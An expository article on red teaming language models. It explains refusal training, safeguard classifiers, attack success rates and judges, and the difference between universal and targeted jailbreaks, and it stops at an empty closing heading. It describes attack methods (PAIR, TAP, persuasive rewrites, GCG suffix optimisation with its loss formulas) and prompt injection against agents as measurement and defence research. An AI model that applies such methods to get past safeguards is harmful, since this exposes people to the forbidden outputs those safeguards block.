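# Universal and targeted attacks: what red teaming of AI models samples

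## How red teaming tests a model's safeguards

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points before an enemy does. The term comes from military exercises where one group plays the enemy. In artificial intelligence, it usually means testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or a script for a fraud. Each forbidden output the tester seeks is a *request*, and a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards is a *jailbreak*.

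Some jailbreaks unlock one request and fail on the next. Others, known as universal jailbreaks, work on most requests in a harmful field. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains the safeguards on one of its models, identifies universal jailbreaks as the most concerning category. A test can count only the failures it finds, and it is far from clear that ordinary red teaming finds universal jailbreaks. Whether it does depends largely on how the safeguards work and what the test does to them.

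### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. It learns to refuse requests only later, during fine-tuning, when the developer gives it prompts paired with good replies and adjusts its internal parameters to make those replies more probable. For safety, the developer includes harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training examples, yet the model then gave safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

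Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In the traditional version, the score depends on whether the model refused when it should have. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in o3, an OpenAI model. The model fully answered a question about igniting pyrotechnic material when it was worded in dry, technical terms, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. It had learned to react more to the apparent intent of a prompt than to the danger of the answer.

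For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the helpfulness of a reply and *s* its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply scores 0 however helpful it is, and a cautious partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal. In a controlled comparison, the new reward made replies to ambiguous prompts safer and kept safety on openly malicious prompts about the same.

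Under either reward, the model learns a tendency from examples, and that tendency can fail on prompts unlike those examples. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%.

### Safeguard classifiers

Because training leaves gaps, some developers add *safeguard classifiers*, separate and usually smaller models that read the traffic and block what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers have developed. An earlier system had an input classifier for the user's prompt and an output classifier for the reply as the model wrote it. Attackers found that they could get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt. Anthropic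 responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Because running a good classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, a later version uses a classifier that needs less compute to screen everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one.

Any classifier also needs a threshold, and a strict threshold blocks harmless users. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of this by setting its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A harmful request then needs more disguise to get through. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier and still obtain nothing worse than the probably benign material in the margin.

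Developers can put defences in other places too. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists options including changing the user's prompt before the model reads it and intervening inside the model while it generates. Testers may attack the trained model alone or together with all the safeguards around it, and the results can be very different.

### One test from start to finish

Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a large red-teaming test with all the usual parts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on the Anthropic models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

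The tester starts with a list of requests, here 7,826 in ten categories that range from hate speech to malware and child safety. The tester then chooses how to attack. Franco used four methods, with a second language model as the attacker. This was an openly available model whose refusals had been removed so that it would carry out the attacks. Each attack has a budget, which is the maximum number of tries on each request. A judge then decides which replies count as successes, and the tester calculates a score from those decisions.

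That score is nearly always the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, that a judge counts as successful under a stated rule. Franco computes it over attempts:

ASR = confirmed jailbreaks ÷ total attempts × 100%

| Attack | What it does with a request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | Wraps it in one of six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
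| PAP | Rewrites it once with a persuasive framing, without seeing any reply | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | Reads the refusal and rewrites, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | Grows a tree of rewrites up to three levels deep and prunes the weak branches | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first figure in the bottom row comes from 667 confirmed jailbreaks in 7,826 attempts. An attempt in that row is a whole tree search on one request, however many prompts the search sends. For h4rm3l, each of the six disguises counts as a separate attempt, so the same list of requests yields 46,956 attempts. The PAIR figures are rougher than the rest because that attack covered only part of the list. Franco also left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a finished product, and expects these would lower the success of real attacks.

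### The judge

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes the model's reply and the original request and returns true or false. The judge gets the original request because a jailbreak may change the wording so much that nobody could tell from the prompt what the attacker wanted.

The type of judge varies between studies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used a classifier, 35 a language model with grading instructions, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human readers, often in combination. They then gave eight automated judges the same replies. On 520 replies from one Llama-3 model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator arrived at 5.0%. Some of that spread comes from error and some from different definitions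 of success. For example, a list of refusal phrases counts any reply that contains none of them as a success, even if the reply is an obvious joke.

Franco judged replies in two stages. A fast scorer rated them during the attack and guided the search. A panel of five models from five companies then reviewed every reply the scorer had flagged, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them rated it harmful. The panel rejected many of the flagged replies, upholding only 15.5% of those for PAIR against Opus 4.8. The success rate also depends on the voting rule. For TAP and PAP pooled, the rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one vote out of five is enough, 5.76% under the four-vote rule and 1.37% if the panel must be unanimous. The panel never saw replies that the scorer had missed, so Franco treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

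### People, programs and benchmarks

"Red teaming" covers at least three activities, and they yield different kinds of evidence.

In open-ended human red teaming, testers choose their own methods and change them as they learn. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to people who could find a single strategy that drew detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Language models graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. Against the older pair of classifiers, participants sent about 695,000 prompts and found 13 attacks that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions. This work is slow, and its results depend on who takes part. But people bring abilities that programs may lack, and *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large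 Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) mentions social engineering and specialist knowledge as examples.

Automated search uses a program to look for attacks, as Franco did. The program covers thousands of requests cheaply without an expert present, but it tries only the attacks its algorithm generates.

A fixed benchmark is a published list that anyone can run again. AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, was the one Wan and colleagues found most often in their review. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes benchmarks from searches. A benchmark samples a declared set of inputs, so it can be used to estimate a model's performance on that set and compare it with another model's. A search changes its inputs as it finds new attacks. It is better at discovering failures, but by itself it cannot measure how common they are.

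Real tests combine these methods. Franco ran an automated search over a fixed list. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, ran its newest automated attackers against the model, and used difficult requests from human red teamers. A statement that a model "passed red teaming" could refer to any of these three tests.

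### What the tester can see and change

Two tests with the same requests and the same judge can still differ in how much of the model the tester can see. With *white-box* access, the tester can see the model's parameters and the gradients that show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A program can use these to find changes to a prompt that make a forbidden answer more likely. With *black-box* access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the replies, as an ordinary customer would. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access, and Franco's test was black-box throughout. The distinction is not strict, because an attacker who can't see the target's internals can prepare an attack on another model and then try it on the target.

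Tests also differ in whether the attack responds to the model. A *static* attack is complete before the test begins, while an *adaptive* one changes based on what the model does. In Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, and the two attacks that use the model's replies succeeded roughly 5% to 9% of the time. On Fable 5.1, however, PAP came within about a percentage point of the full tree search without using any replies. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference from the other two models. Still, writing a new version of each request can evidently achieve much of what feedback does.

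A low attack success rate (ASR) against static attacks is weak evidence of safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the habit of testing defences on stored jailbreak prompts that worked on some earlier model when researchers published them. A defence can do well on such a test because it recognises the old prompts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar weakness in defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On a small open model, several defences with low ASRs against static attacks had ASRs of up to 50% once the attacker could watch the outcomes and revise the attack.

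Even an adaptive test covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of just ten tokens, and models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Anthropic's bounty hunters, by comparison, produced 695,000 prompts. The sample isn't random either, because testers start from requests that someone thought to write down and try methods that they already know or that their programs already use. Franco's tree search takes one request at a time and can stop once a reply scores high enough, so its attack success rate does not show whether a successful prompt would also have worked on the other 7,825 requests. The whole campaign could miss a flaw that appears only when a prompt contains one unlikely string of characters.

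## What "universal" and "targeted" mean

A *targeted attack* is made for one request. A *universal attack* works on most requests in a stated set. The same attack can be both, because "targeted" describes how an attack was made and "universal" describes what it can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls targeted attacks "goal-specific", and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls them "instance-specific".

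### A table of attacks and requests

Give each attack a row and each request a column. In the cell where attack *a* meets request *x*, write *S*(*a*, *x*) = 1 if the attack gets the model to fulfil the request and 0 if it doesn't. The *breadth* of an attack is the average of its row, which is the share of the requests on which it works. With *n* requests:

*b*(*a*) = (*S*(*a*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + *S*(*a*, *x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *S*(*a*, *x*<sub>n</sub>)) ÷ *n*

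Here are two imaginary models, each tested with the same five attacks on the same five requests.

| Attack | Model A, requests 1 to 5 | Breadth on A | Model B, requests 1 to 5 | Breadth on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 20% | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 20% | 1 1 1 1 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 20% | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 20% | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% |

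On model A, each of the five attacks unlocks only one request, a different one each time. On model B, attack 3 unlocks every request and the other four unlock none. Two common scoring methods give both models the same scores.

| Score | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Average all 25 cells | 20% | 20% |
| Best attack per request | Share of columns with at least one success | 100% | 100% |
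| Maximum breadth | Highest row average | 20% | 100% |

On both models, every request has at least one attack that works. Only model B has a single attack that works for every request. The second property implies the first, but the reverse is not true because different requests may need different attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the two scores as formulas that differ only in the order of two operations. For the best attack per request, the tester takes the maximum over attacks within each column and then averages over the requests. For maximum breadth, the tester averages over the requests within each row and then takes the maximum over attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both scores. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used it for the best attack per request, while the paper introducing GPTFuzzer, a program that generates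 jailbreaks, used it for maximum breadth. Model A's "Top-1" score would be 100% under the first usage and 20% under the second.

The best-attack-per-request score puts some limits on maximum breadth. Suppose a tester tries *m* attacks, and for a share *U* of the requests, at least one attack works. Maximum breadth cannot exceed *U*, because no single attack can work on more requests than all the attacks combined. It also cannot fall below *U*/*m*, because *m* attacks that each worked on a smaller share could not cover *U* together. With five attacks and a score of 100%, the limits are 20% and 100%, and models A and B are at the two ends. With a hundred attacks and the same score, the lower limit drops to 1%, so the score limits breadth less as the tester tries more attacks.

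Many tests fill in only part of the table. For example, Franco's tree search tries each prompt on a single request, so it fills in only the diagonal.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used a program to make 1,200 suffixes (strings of text that follow the request) for Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Each suffix was optimised for a single request. They then combined every suffix with 741 harmful requests, which filled a table of almost 900,000 cells. Their "universality score" for a suffix is its breadth. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes at the top of that range are universal in effect, even though each was made as a targeted attack.

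A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times and recording the share of runs that succeed, so that a cell holds a rate instead of a 0 or a 1. A breadth of 50% could then mean that the attack works every time on half the requests, or half the time on every request. The second is much better for an attacker who can retry, because ten independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%, on every request. Reports of breadth should therefore include the number of tries.

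### Universal over what?

The idea of a universal attack comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "bus" to a picture. Before 2016, researchers mostly fooled these programs by calculating a faint pattern of changes for one particular picture, and the next picture needed a new calculation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern *v* that would change the label of most pictures. If *k*(*x*) is the label the classifier gives to picture *x*, their condition is:

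P(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The pattern changes the label of a randomly drawn picture with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The researcher picks *δ*, which sets the minimum share of pictures the pattern must work on. Patterns calculated from 10,000 pictures changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other pictures, depending on the classifier and on how the researchers limited the pattern's size.

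Those were new pictures, which matters because an attack usually does better on the inputs used to build it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate "in-sample" success rates from rates on requests that played no part in making or choosing the attack. Only the second kind of rate shows that an attack will work on requests its maker never considered.

For language models, the requests fall into harm domains, such as fraud or biological weapons, and an attack can be universal in one domain and useless in another. Developers protect some domains much more heavily than others. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A single breadth figure for a mixed list can hide an attack's failure in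 one domain. If a list has 90 requests about fraud and 10 about biological weapons, an attack that works on all the fraud requests and none of the biological weapons requests has a breadth of 90%.

An attack can also work on more than one model, which is called *transfer*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their patterns as "doubly universal" because they worked on new classifiers as well as new pictures. The pattern they made for one classifier changed at least 53% of labels on each of five others. But an attack can transfer without working on many inputs, and vice versa.

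Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found attacks that generalised across requests but did not transfer to other models. They optimised each prefix, made of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, against a whole set of harmful requests on one language model. Several of these prefixes made that model more willing to help with requests not used in the optimisation, but they had almost no effect on other models, even ones that accept inputs of the same size.

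The opposite case comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public competition in prompt injection, with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. The organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Each attack was rerun in its original scenario, so these figures measure transfer between models but not whether an attack works in other scenarios. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is on the original model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally.

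Attacks on agents can also be universal across surrounding contexts. The attacker hides an instruction inside other material and may not know what the agent has read before it or what the user asked for. An instruction that works in one email thread may fail in another, even if the harmful action is the same. In the competition, each of the 41 scenarios had its own context and its own harmful action, so an attack that succeeded in many scenarios was universal across both.

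### The older meaning of "targeted"

In research on image classifiers, "targeted" usually refers instead to the output the attacker wants. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input altered so that the classifier gives it a particular wrong label, chosen in advance by the attacker. For example, an attacker might alter a picture of a bus so that the classifier labels it an ostrich. An untargeted example only has to get some wrong label.

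*Security Matters* (2018), a survey, traces the confusion to an even earlier classification of attacks, in which "targeted" referred to a particular input. That made sense in network security, where a detector usually has only two outputs, "intrusion" and "no intrusion", so there is only one wrong output an attacker could want. When there were thousands of possible labels, the attacker's choice of output became interesting, and "targeted" came to refer to that choice. Calling an attack on one request "targeted" is closer to the earlier sense.

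Under the image researchers' definition, an attack can be both universal and targeted. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues optimised one pattern on 20 pictures from the same class to make classifiers assign them all to a second, chosen class. The pattern was universal across the 20 pictures and targeted at the chosen class.

### Four working definitions

Groups that test language models for universal jailbreaks have had to decide how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a definition for Anthropic's first safeguard classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it for the later versions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set a numerical threshold for the research organisation FAR.AI. Davies gives an informal description.

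| Source | What counts as the attack | Set of requests | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A prompting approach, possibly automated | One domain | "The vast majority" |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A jailbreak strategy | Eight CBRN questions | More than five for a "high-risk vulnerability", all eight for a universal attack |
| Timm and colleagues | One combination of techniques with every setting fixed | 72 requests in each of five domains | 75% in at least one domain |
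| Davies | A "recipe" | Not specified | "Consistently" |

The definitions share a core idea but differ on how many questions an attack must answer. Davies contrasts a recipe that keeps yielding accurate harmful information with a one-off toxic response. Sharma and colleagues say that a universal jailbreak effectively turns the model into a version without safeguards. When Cunningham and colleagues restate the earlier definition, they change "the vast majority" to "a majority". An attack that answers five of their eight questions (62.5%) meets the looser wording but falls short of their own threshold for a high-risk vulnerability.

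More than five out of eight means at least six, or 75%, the same share that Timm and colleagues require. But the two tests are far from equivalent, because eight questions are a small sample. An attack that works on exactly half of all requests in a domain would succeed on six or more of eight randomly drawn questions about 14% of the time. On 72 randomly drawn requests, its chance of reaching 75% would be less than one in ten thousand. Timm and colleagues write "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, so it is unclear whether exactly 54 successes out of 72 would pass.

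The bounty hunters in the two Anthropic studies also knew which questions they had to get answered and could adjust a strategy until it handled them, so their results are in-sample. Timm and colleagues assembled their combinations from a list of known techniques before running them on the requests. Passing the FAR.AI test is therefore better evidence of how an attack would do on further requests from the same domain.

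Each definition also sets a standard for the answers, and a lenient standard makes any attack look broader. Sharma and colleagues require highly detailed and specific information, but in practice they used the same half-detail threshold as Cunningham and colleagues. Timm and colleagues had three automated graders check whether the reply complied, whether it addressed the original request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful items on a checklist. Davies's description has no grading rule or threshold, which suits a short talk but means two testers could disagree about the same attack.

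### What counts as one attack

All these definitions depend on what belongs in a row, which the table doesn't specify. Suppose an attacker has a template that works well but needs a few words changed for each request. Most people would call this one broad attack, although under a literal reading each version is a new prompt that succeeds on one request.

Chouldechova and colleagues handle this by defining an attack as a transformation, a rule that takes a request and returns a prompt. Examples are "add this suffix" and "put the request in this slot". A slot template then takes up a single row, and its breadth is easy to measure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier competition run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes one template with a slot for the harmful task that worked on 58% of the scenarios tested with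 Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

Breadth is harder to measure when people reword attacks themselves and nobody has written down the rule. Both competition papers looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and linking texts with similar lists. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish these groups from shared strategies, such as faking the model's own reasoning, because two attacks can use the same strategy with hardly any wording in common. The 63 attacks in their largest group together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

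The figure of 21 out of 41 (51%) is a best-attack-per-request score within the group, not a measure of breadth. It counts a scenario if any of the 63 versions worked there, and it leaves out versions that failed. A single version's breadth could be much lower than 51%, or it could be higher if nobody tried the template in some of the remaining scenarios.

A program that searches for a new prompt for each request is harder to classify. The prompts it finds for two requests may have nothing in common, and each may be useless on any other request. But someone who has the program can use it to get answers to one request after another. Whether the attack is narrow or universal therefore depends on whether "the attack" means a single prompt or the whole program.

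| Unit | Template reworded for each request | Program that searches anew for each request |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string | Many narrow attacks | Many narrow attacks |
| A fixed rule for turning requests into prompts | One broad attack | Many narrow attacks |
| The whole procedure | One broad attack | One broad attack |

The existing definitions belong in different rows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues would exclude the program, since a universal pattern was meant to avoid a new calculation for every picture. Sharma and colleagues would include it if it was reliable enough, because their "prompting approach" may be automated. Timm and colleagues test only static attacks, and they count a single rewrite by a language model as static. They leave adaptive programs for future work because a fresh search for every request would have required too many resources.

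None of these choices is wrong, but a very narrow or very broad unit makes "universal" meaningless. If the unit is the complete prompt, including the request, no attack can work on a second request. If the unit can be any procedure, hiring a skilled red teamer and giving them enough time may be a universal attack on every model in use. Hiring an expert costs more than copying a string, so a claim about breadth should state the cost as well as the unit.

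Let *F* be the effort of finding or building an attack and *c* the further effort each request takes. Getting answers to *k* requests then takes *F* + *ck*. For a universal string, *F* may be large, but *c* is close to zero, and anyone who receives a copy avoids *F* too. For a search program that is already public, *F* is small and *c* is large. Suppose a string takes 40 hours to find and a program needs half an hour per request. The program takes less time for fewer than 80 requests, and the string takes less time for more than 80. If better hardware cuts the program's time to a few seconds per request, the distinction stops mattering to most attackers. Franco's tree search is a search program of this kind and runs a full search for each request, so its success rate measures its breadth as a procedure.

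### Three premises

With these terms, it is possible to state the case that red teaming gives universal failures too little weight. It rests on three premises:

1. Common scores can come out the same for one universal failure and for many narrow ones.
2. Testers' searches find narrow failures more easily than universal ones.
3. A universal failure carries more risk than many narrow failures with the same score.

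The argument depends on all three claims. If scores already separated the two patterns, readers could tell when a test had found a universal failure. If searches found universal failures as easily as targeted ones, better reporting would solve the problem. And if both patterns carried the same risk, there would be little reason to separate them.

The example of models A and B proves the premise for two scores, the mean and the best attack per request. It doesn't show how often readers of real tests are unable to determine maximum breadth. A tester who has filled in the table can calculate maximum breadth from the same data, and the Anthropic and FAR.AI tests require breadth for success. The premise therefore applies to tests that publish only the common scores, and most strongly to those that try each prompt on a single request.

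Searches are likely to favour narrow failures. An attack that works on every request will work on the first one tried, but so will many attacks that work on no other request. If these narrow attacks are more numerous, a search that stops at its first success will usually find one of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most attacks in its competition were closely tailored to one scenario and one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues add that optimising a suffix for several requests at once, the standard way to make it more universal, takes a lot of computation.

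Some searches do find broad attacks, however. Many of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for one request also worked on others, and they found a way to increase this breadth, up to fivefold in some cases, without extra computation. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks on some leading models by combining known techniques at random. Incentives can also push people towards broad attacks. The earlier agent competition gave prizes partly for the total number of successes, so a participant could use one reusable template to score many times. How strongly a search favours narrow failures therefore depends on its method and on what the organisers reward.

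The premise about risk rests on an argument from Sharma and colleagues about what a language model would have to do to give a non-expert the abilities of an expert in, for example, chemical weapons. Its answers would have to be detailed, specific and reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. It would also have to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. A universal jailbreak provides all of this. If each of the five requests covers one step of a five-step project, a novice has to find only one attack against model B but five against model A. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* likewise rates universal triggers as the stronger threat because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation.

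This argument is strongest for harms that require many answers and weakest where a single answer is enough. It also assumes that each new attack takes real effort to find, which may not hold if a search program can find them easily. Model B may even be easier to repair. A developer who learns of attack 3 might remove all five of model B's failures with one fix, whereas model A could need five separate fixes. But the developer has to find attack 3 first, and a test that goes through requests one by one may miss it.

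## Triggers and suffixes that work on many inputs

An attacker can search for a universal attack by scoring each candidate on many inputs. Researchers did this first with pictures, then with text, and in 2023 with chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Each time, they found a single pattern or string that worked on most inputs. Later experiments on the internals of language models help explain why such strings exist, and this explanation changes what a tester can conclude from a count of successful attacks.

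### Patterns for pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal pattern up one picture at a time. Their program adds the current pattern to a picture and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, the program finds the smallest addition to the pattern that would change it, makes that addition, and trims the pattern to stay within a size limit. It goes through the whole set of pictures repeatedly until the pattern changes enough labels. One version of the limit let each pixel value change by at most 10, when the largest value in a typical picture is about 250, so the pattern was hard to see.

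For one classifier with 1,000 possible labels, a pattern calculated from only 500 pictures changed more than 30% of the labels on new pictures.

To explain why one small pattern can change the labels of many pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied how classifiers divide up the space of possible pictures. Each label covers a region of that space, and every picture has a shortest route out of its region. If these routes pointed in unrelated directions, no such pattern could exist. The researchers calculated the routes for many pictures and found that most lay within a small set of shared directions. A random pattern built from 100 of these directions changed 38% of the labels on other pictures, while random noise of the same strength changed 10%.

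The shared directions also made the weakness hard to repair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one classifier further on pictures that contained ten known universal patterns, then calculated a new pattern against the retrained classifier. The new pattern changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before the retraining. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%. A developer may therefore be able to block a known universal attack without removing the weakness behind it.

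### Triggers for text

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't make a faint change to a sentence. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when placed before any input. They found these triggers by searching ordinary models, not by planting them as in a backdoor attack.

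Let *t* be an input from a collection *T*, *a* the trigger, *f* the model and *y* the output the attacker wants. The search looks for the trigger *a* that minimises:

E<sub>*t*∼*T*</sub> [ *L*(*y*, *f*(*a*; *t*)) ]

The loss *L* falls as the model's output gets closer to *y*, and E is the average over inputs drawn from *T*. A targeted attack would minimise the loss for one input only. Here the attacker minimises the average, so a trigger scores well only if it works on many inputs.

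Wallace and colleagues tried this on several kinds of model, all small by present standards. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another model judged whether one sentence followed from another. On pairs where it did, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89% to below 1%. A third model answered questions by picking words out of a passage. Adding a trigger to the passage made it give the attacker's chosen name in answer to 48% of "who" questions. A six-token trigger made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and in 58% of samples from a version about three times as large.

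Some of these triggers worked because the models had learned shortcuts. In the data for the sentence-pair task, certain words appeared mostly in pairs labelled "contradiction", and the model had learned to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues checked this by taking words from the top of a ranking of such associations instead of searching for triggers. Each of the three words they report cut accuracy to below 4%. The question-answering models had a different shortcut and picked whatever looked like the right type of answer. When the researchers cut every question down to its first word, such as "who?" or "when?", the triggers worked every time, except on "why?", where they worked 96% of the time.

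On pairs with the correct label "contradiction", the triggers cut the sentence-pair models' average accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models chose "follows from" when the two sentences shared many words. An attacker could perhaps exploit this weakness on any given pair by adding the right words, but no fixed word increases the overlap in every pair. A weakness can therefore affect many inputs even if no single string exploits it on all of them.

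### The GCG suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to chatbots. Its method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix, which usually looks like gibberish. Every request has a different answer, and each answer could take many forms, so the attacker can't specify one desired output. GCG therefore targets only the first few words of the reply. Its loss is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing and restating the request. The theory is that a model that starts this way will usually go on to answer.

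Let *s* be the suffix, *x*<sub>j</sub> the *j*th request, and *y*<sub>j</sub> an agreeing first line for that request. The loss for one request is:

*L*<sub>j</sub>(*s*) = −log *p*(*y*<sub>j</sub> | *x*<sub>j</sub>, *s*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model begins its reply with *y*<sub>j</sub> when it reads the request and the suffix. For a targeted attack, the program minimises this loss for one request. For a universal attack on *m* requests, it looks for the one suffix that minimises the sum:

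*L*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + *L*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + … + *L*<sub>m</sub>(*s*)

Zou and colleagues fitted each universal suffix to 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others not used in the search. They also ran a separate search for each of 100 requests. The targets were two open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | A new suffix for each request | One shared suffix, on the 25 requests used to fit it | The same shared suffix, on 100 new requests |
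|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2 | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The drop from the 25 requests to the new ones is small, so little about the suffix was specific to those 25. The Llama-2 row is odd because one shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests, while suffixes made individually succeeded on only 56%. An individual search could in principle have found the shared suffix, so the individual searches must have missed attacks that existed. One possible reason is that, although every search ran for 500 steps, a step of the shared search could test a candidate on up to 25 requests and so gave the program more information.

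This result would count against the premise that searches find narrow failures more easily than universal ones only if it were general, and later figures support the premise. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists GCG results for HarmBench, a benchmark with its own requests and an automated judge.

| Model | Individual suffixes | Shared suffix |
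|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 83.5% | 75.5% |

Here the individual suffixes did better on every model, by a wide margin on Llama-2 and a narrow one on Qwen. The two sets of results used different requests and different judges, so it's unclear which difference caused the reversal. Lenient judging in 2023 may be part of the cause. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study that reports using the same success rule as Zou and colleagues, judged replies with a list of about thirty refusal phrases.

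Fitting one suffix to ten requests takes about as much computation as fitting ten suffixes to one request each, so Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each shared suffix with ten individual ones. They did this three times on each of three models. At least one of the ten individual suffixes had greater breadth than the shared one in all three runs on Qwen2.5, in two on Llama 3.1 and in none on Gemma2.

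How broadly a suffix fitted to a single request works depends heavily on the model. Average breadth was 35% on Qwen2.5, 11% on Gemma2 and 2% on Llama 3.1. The same search would therefore produce mostly narrow attacks on Llama 3.1 and many broad ones on Qwen2.5.

### One direction for refusal

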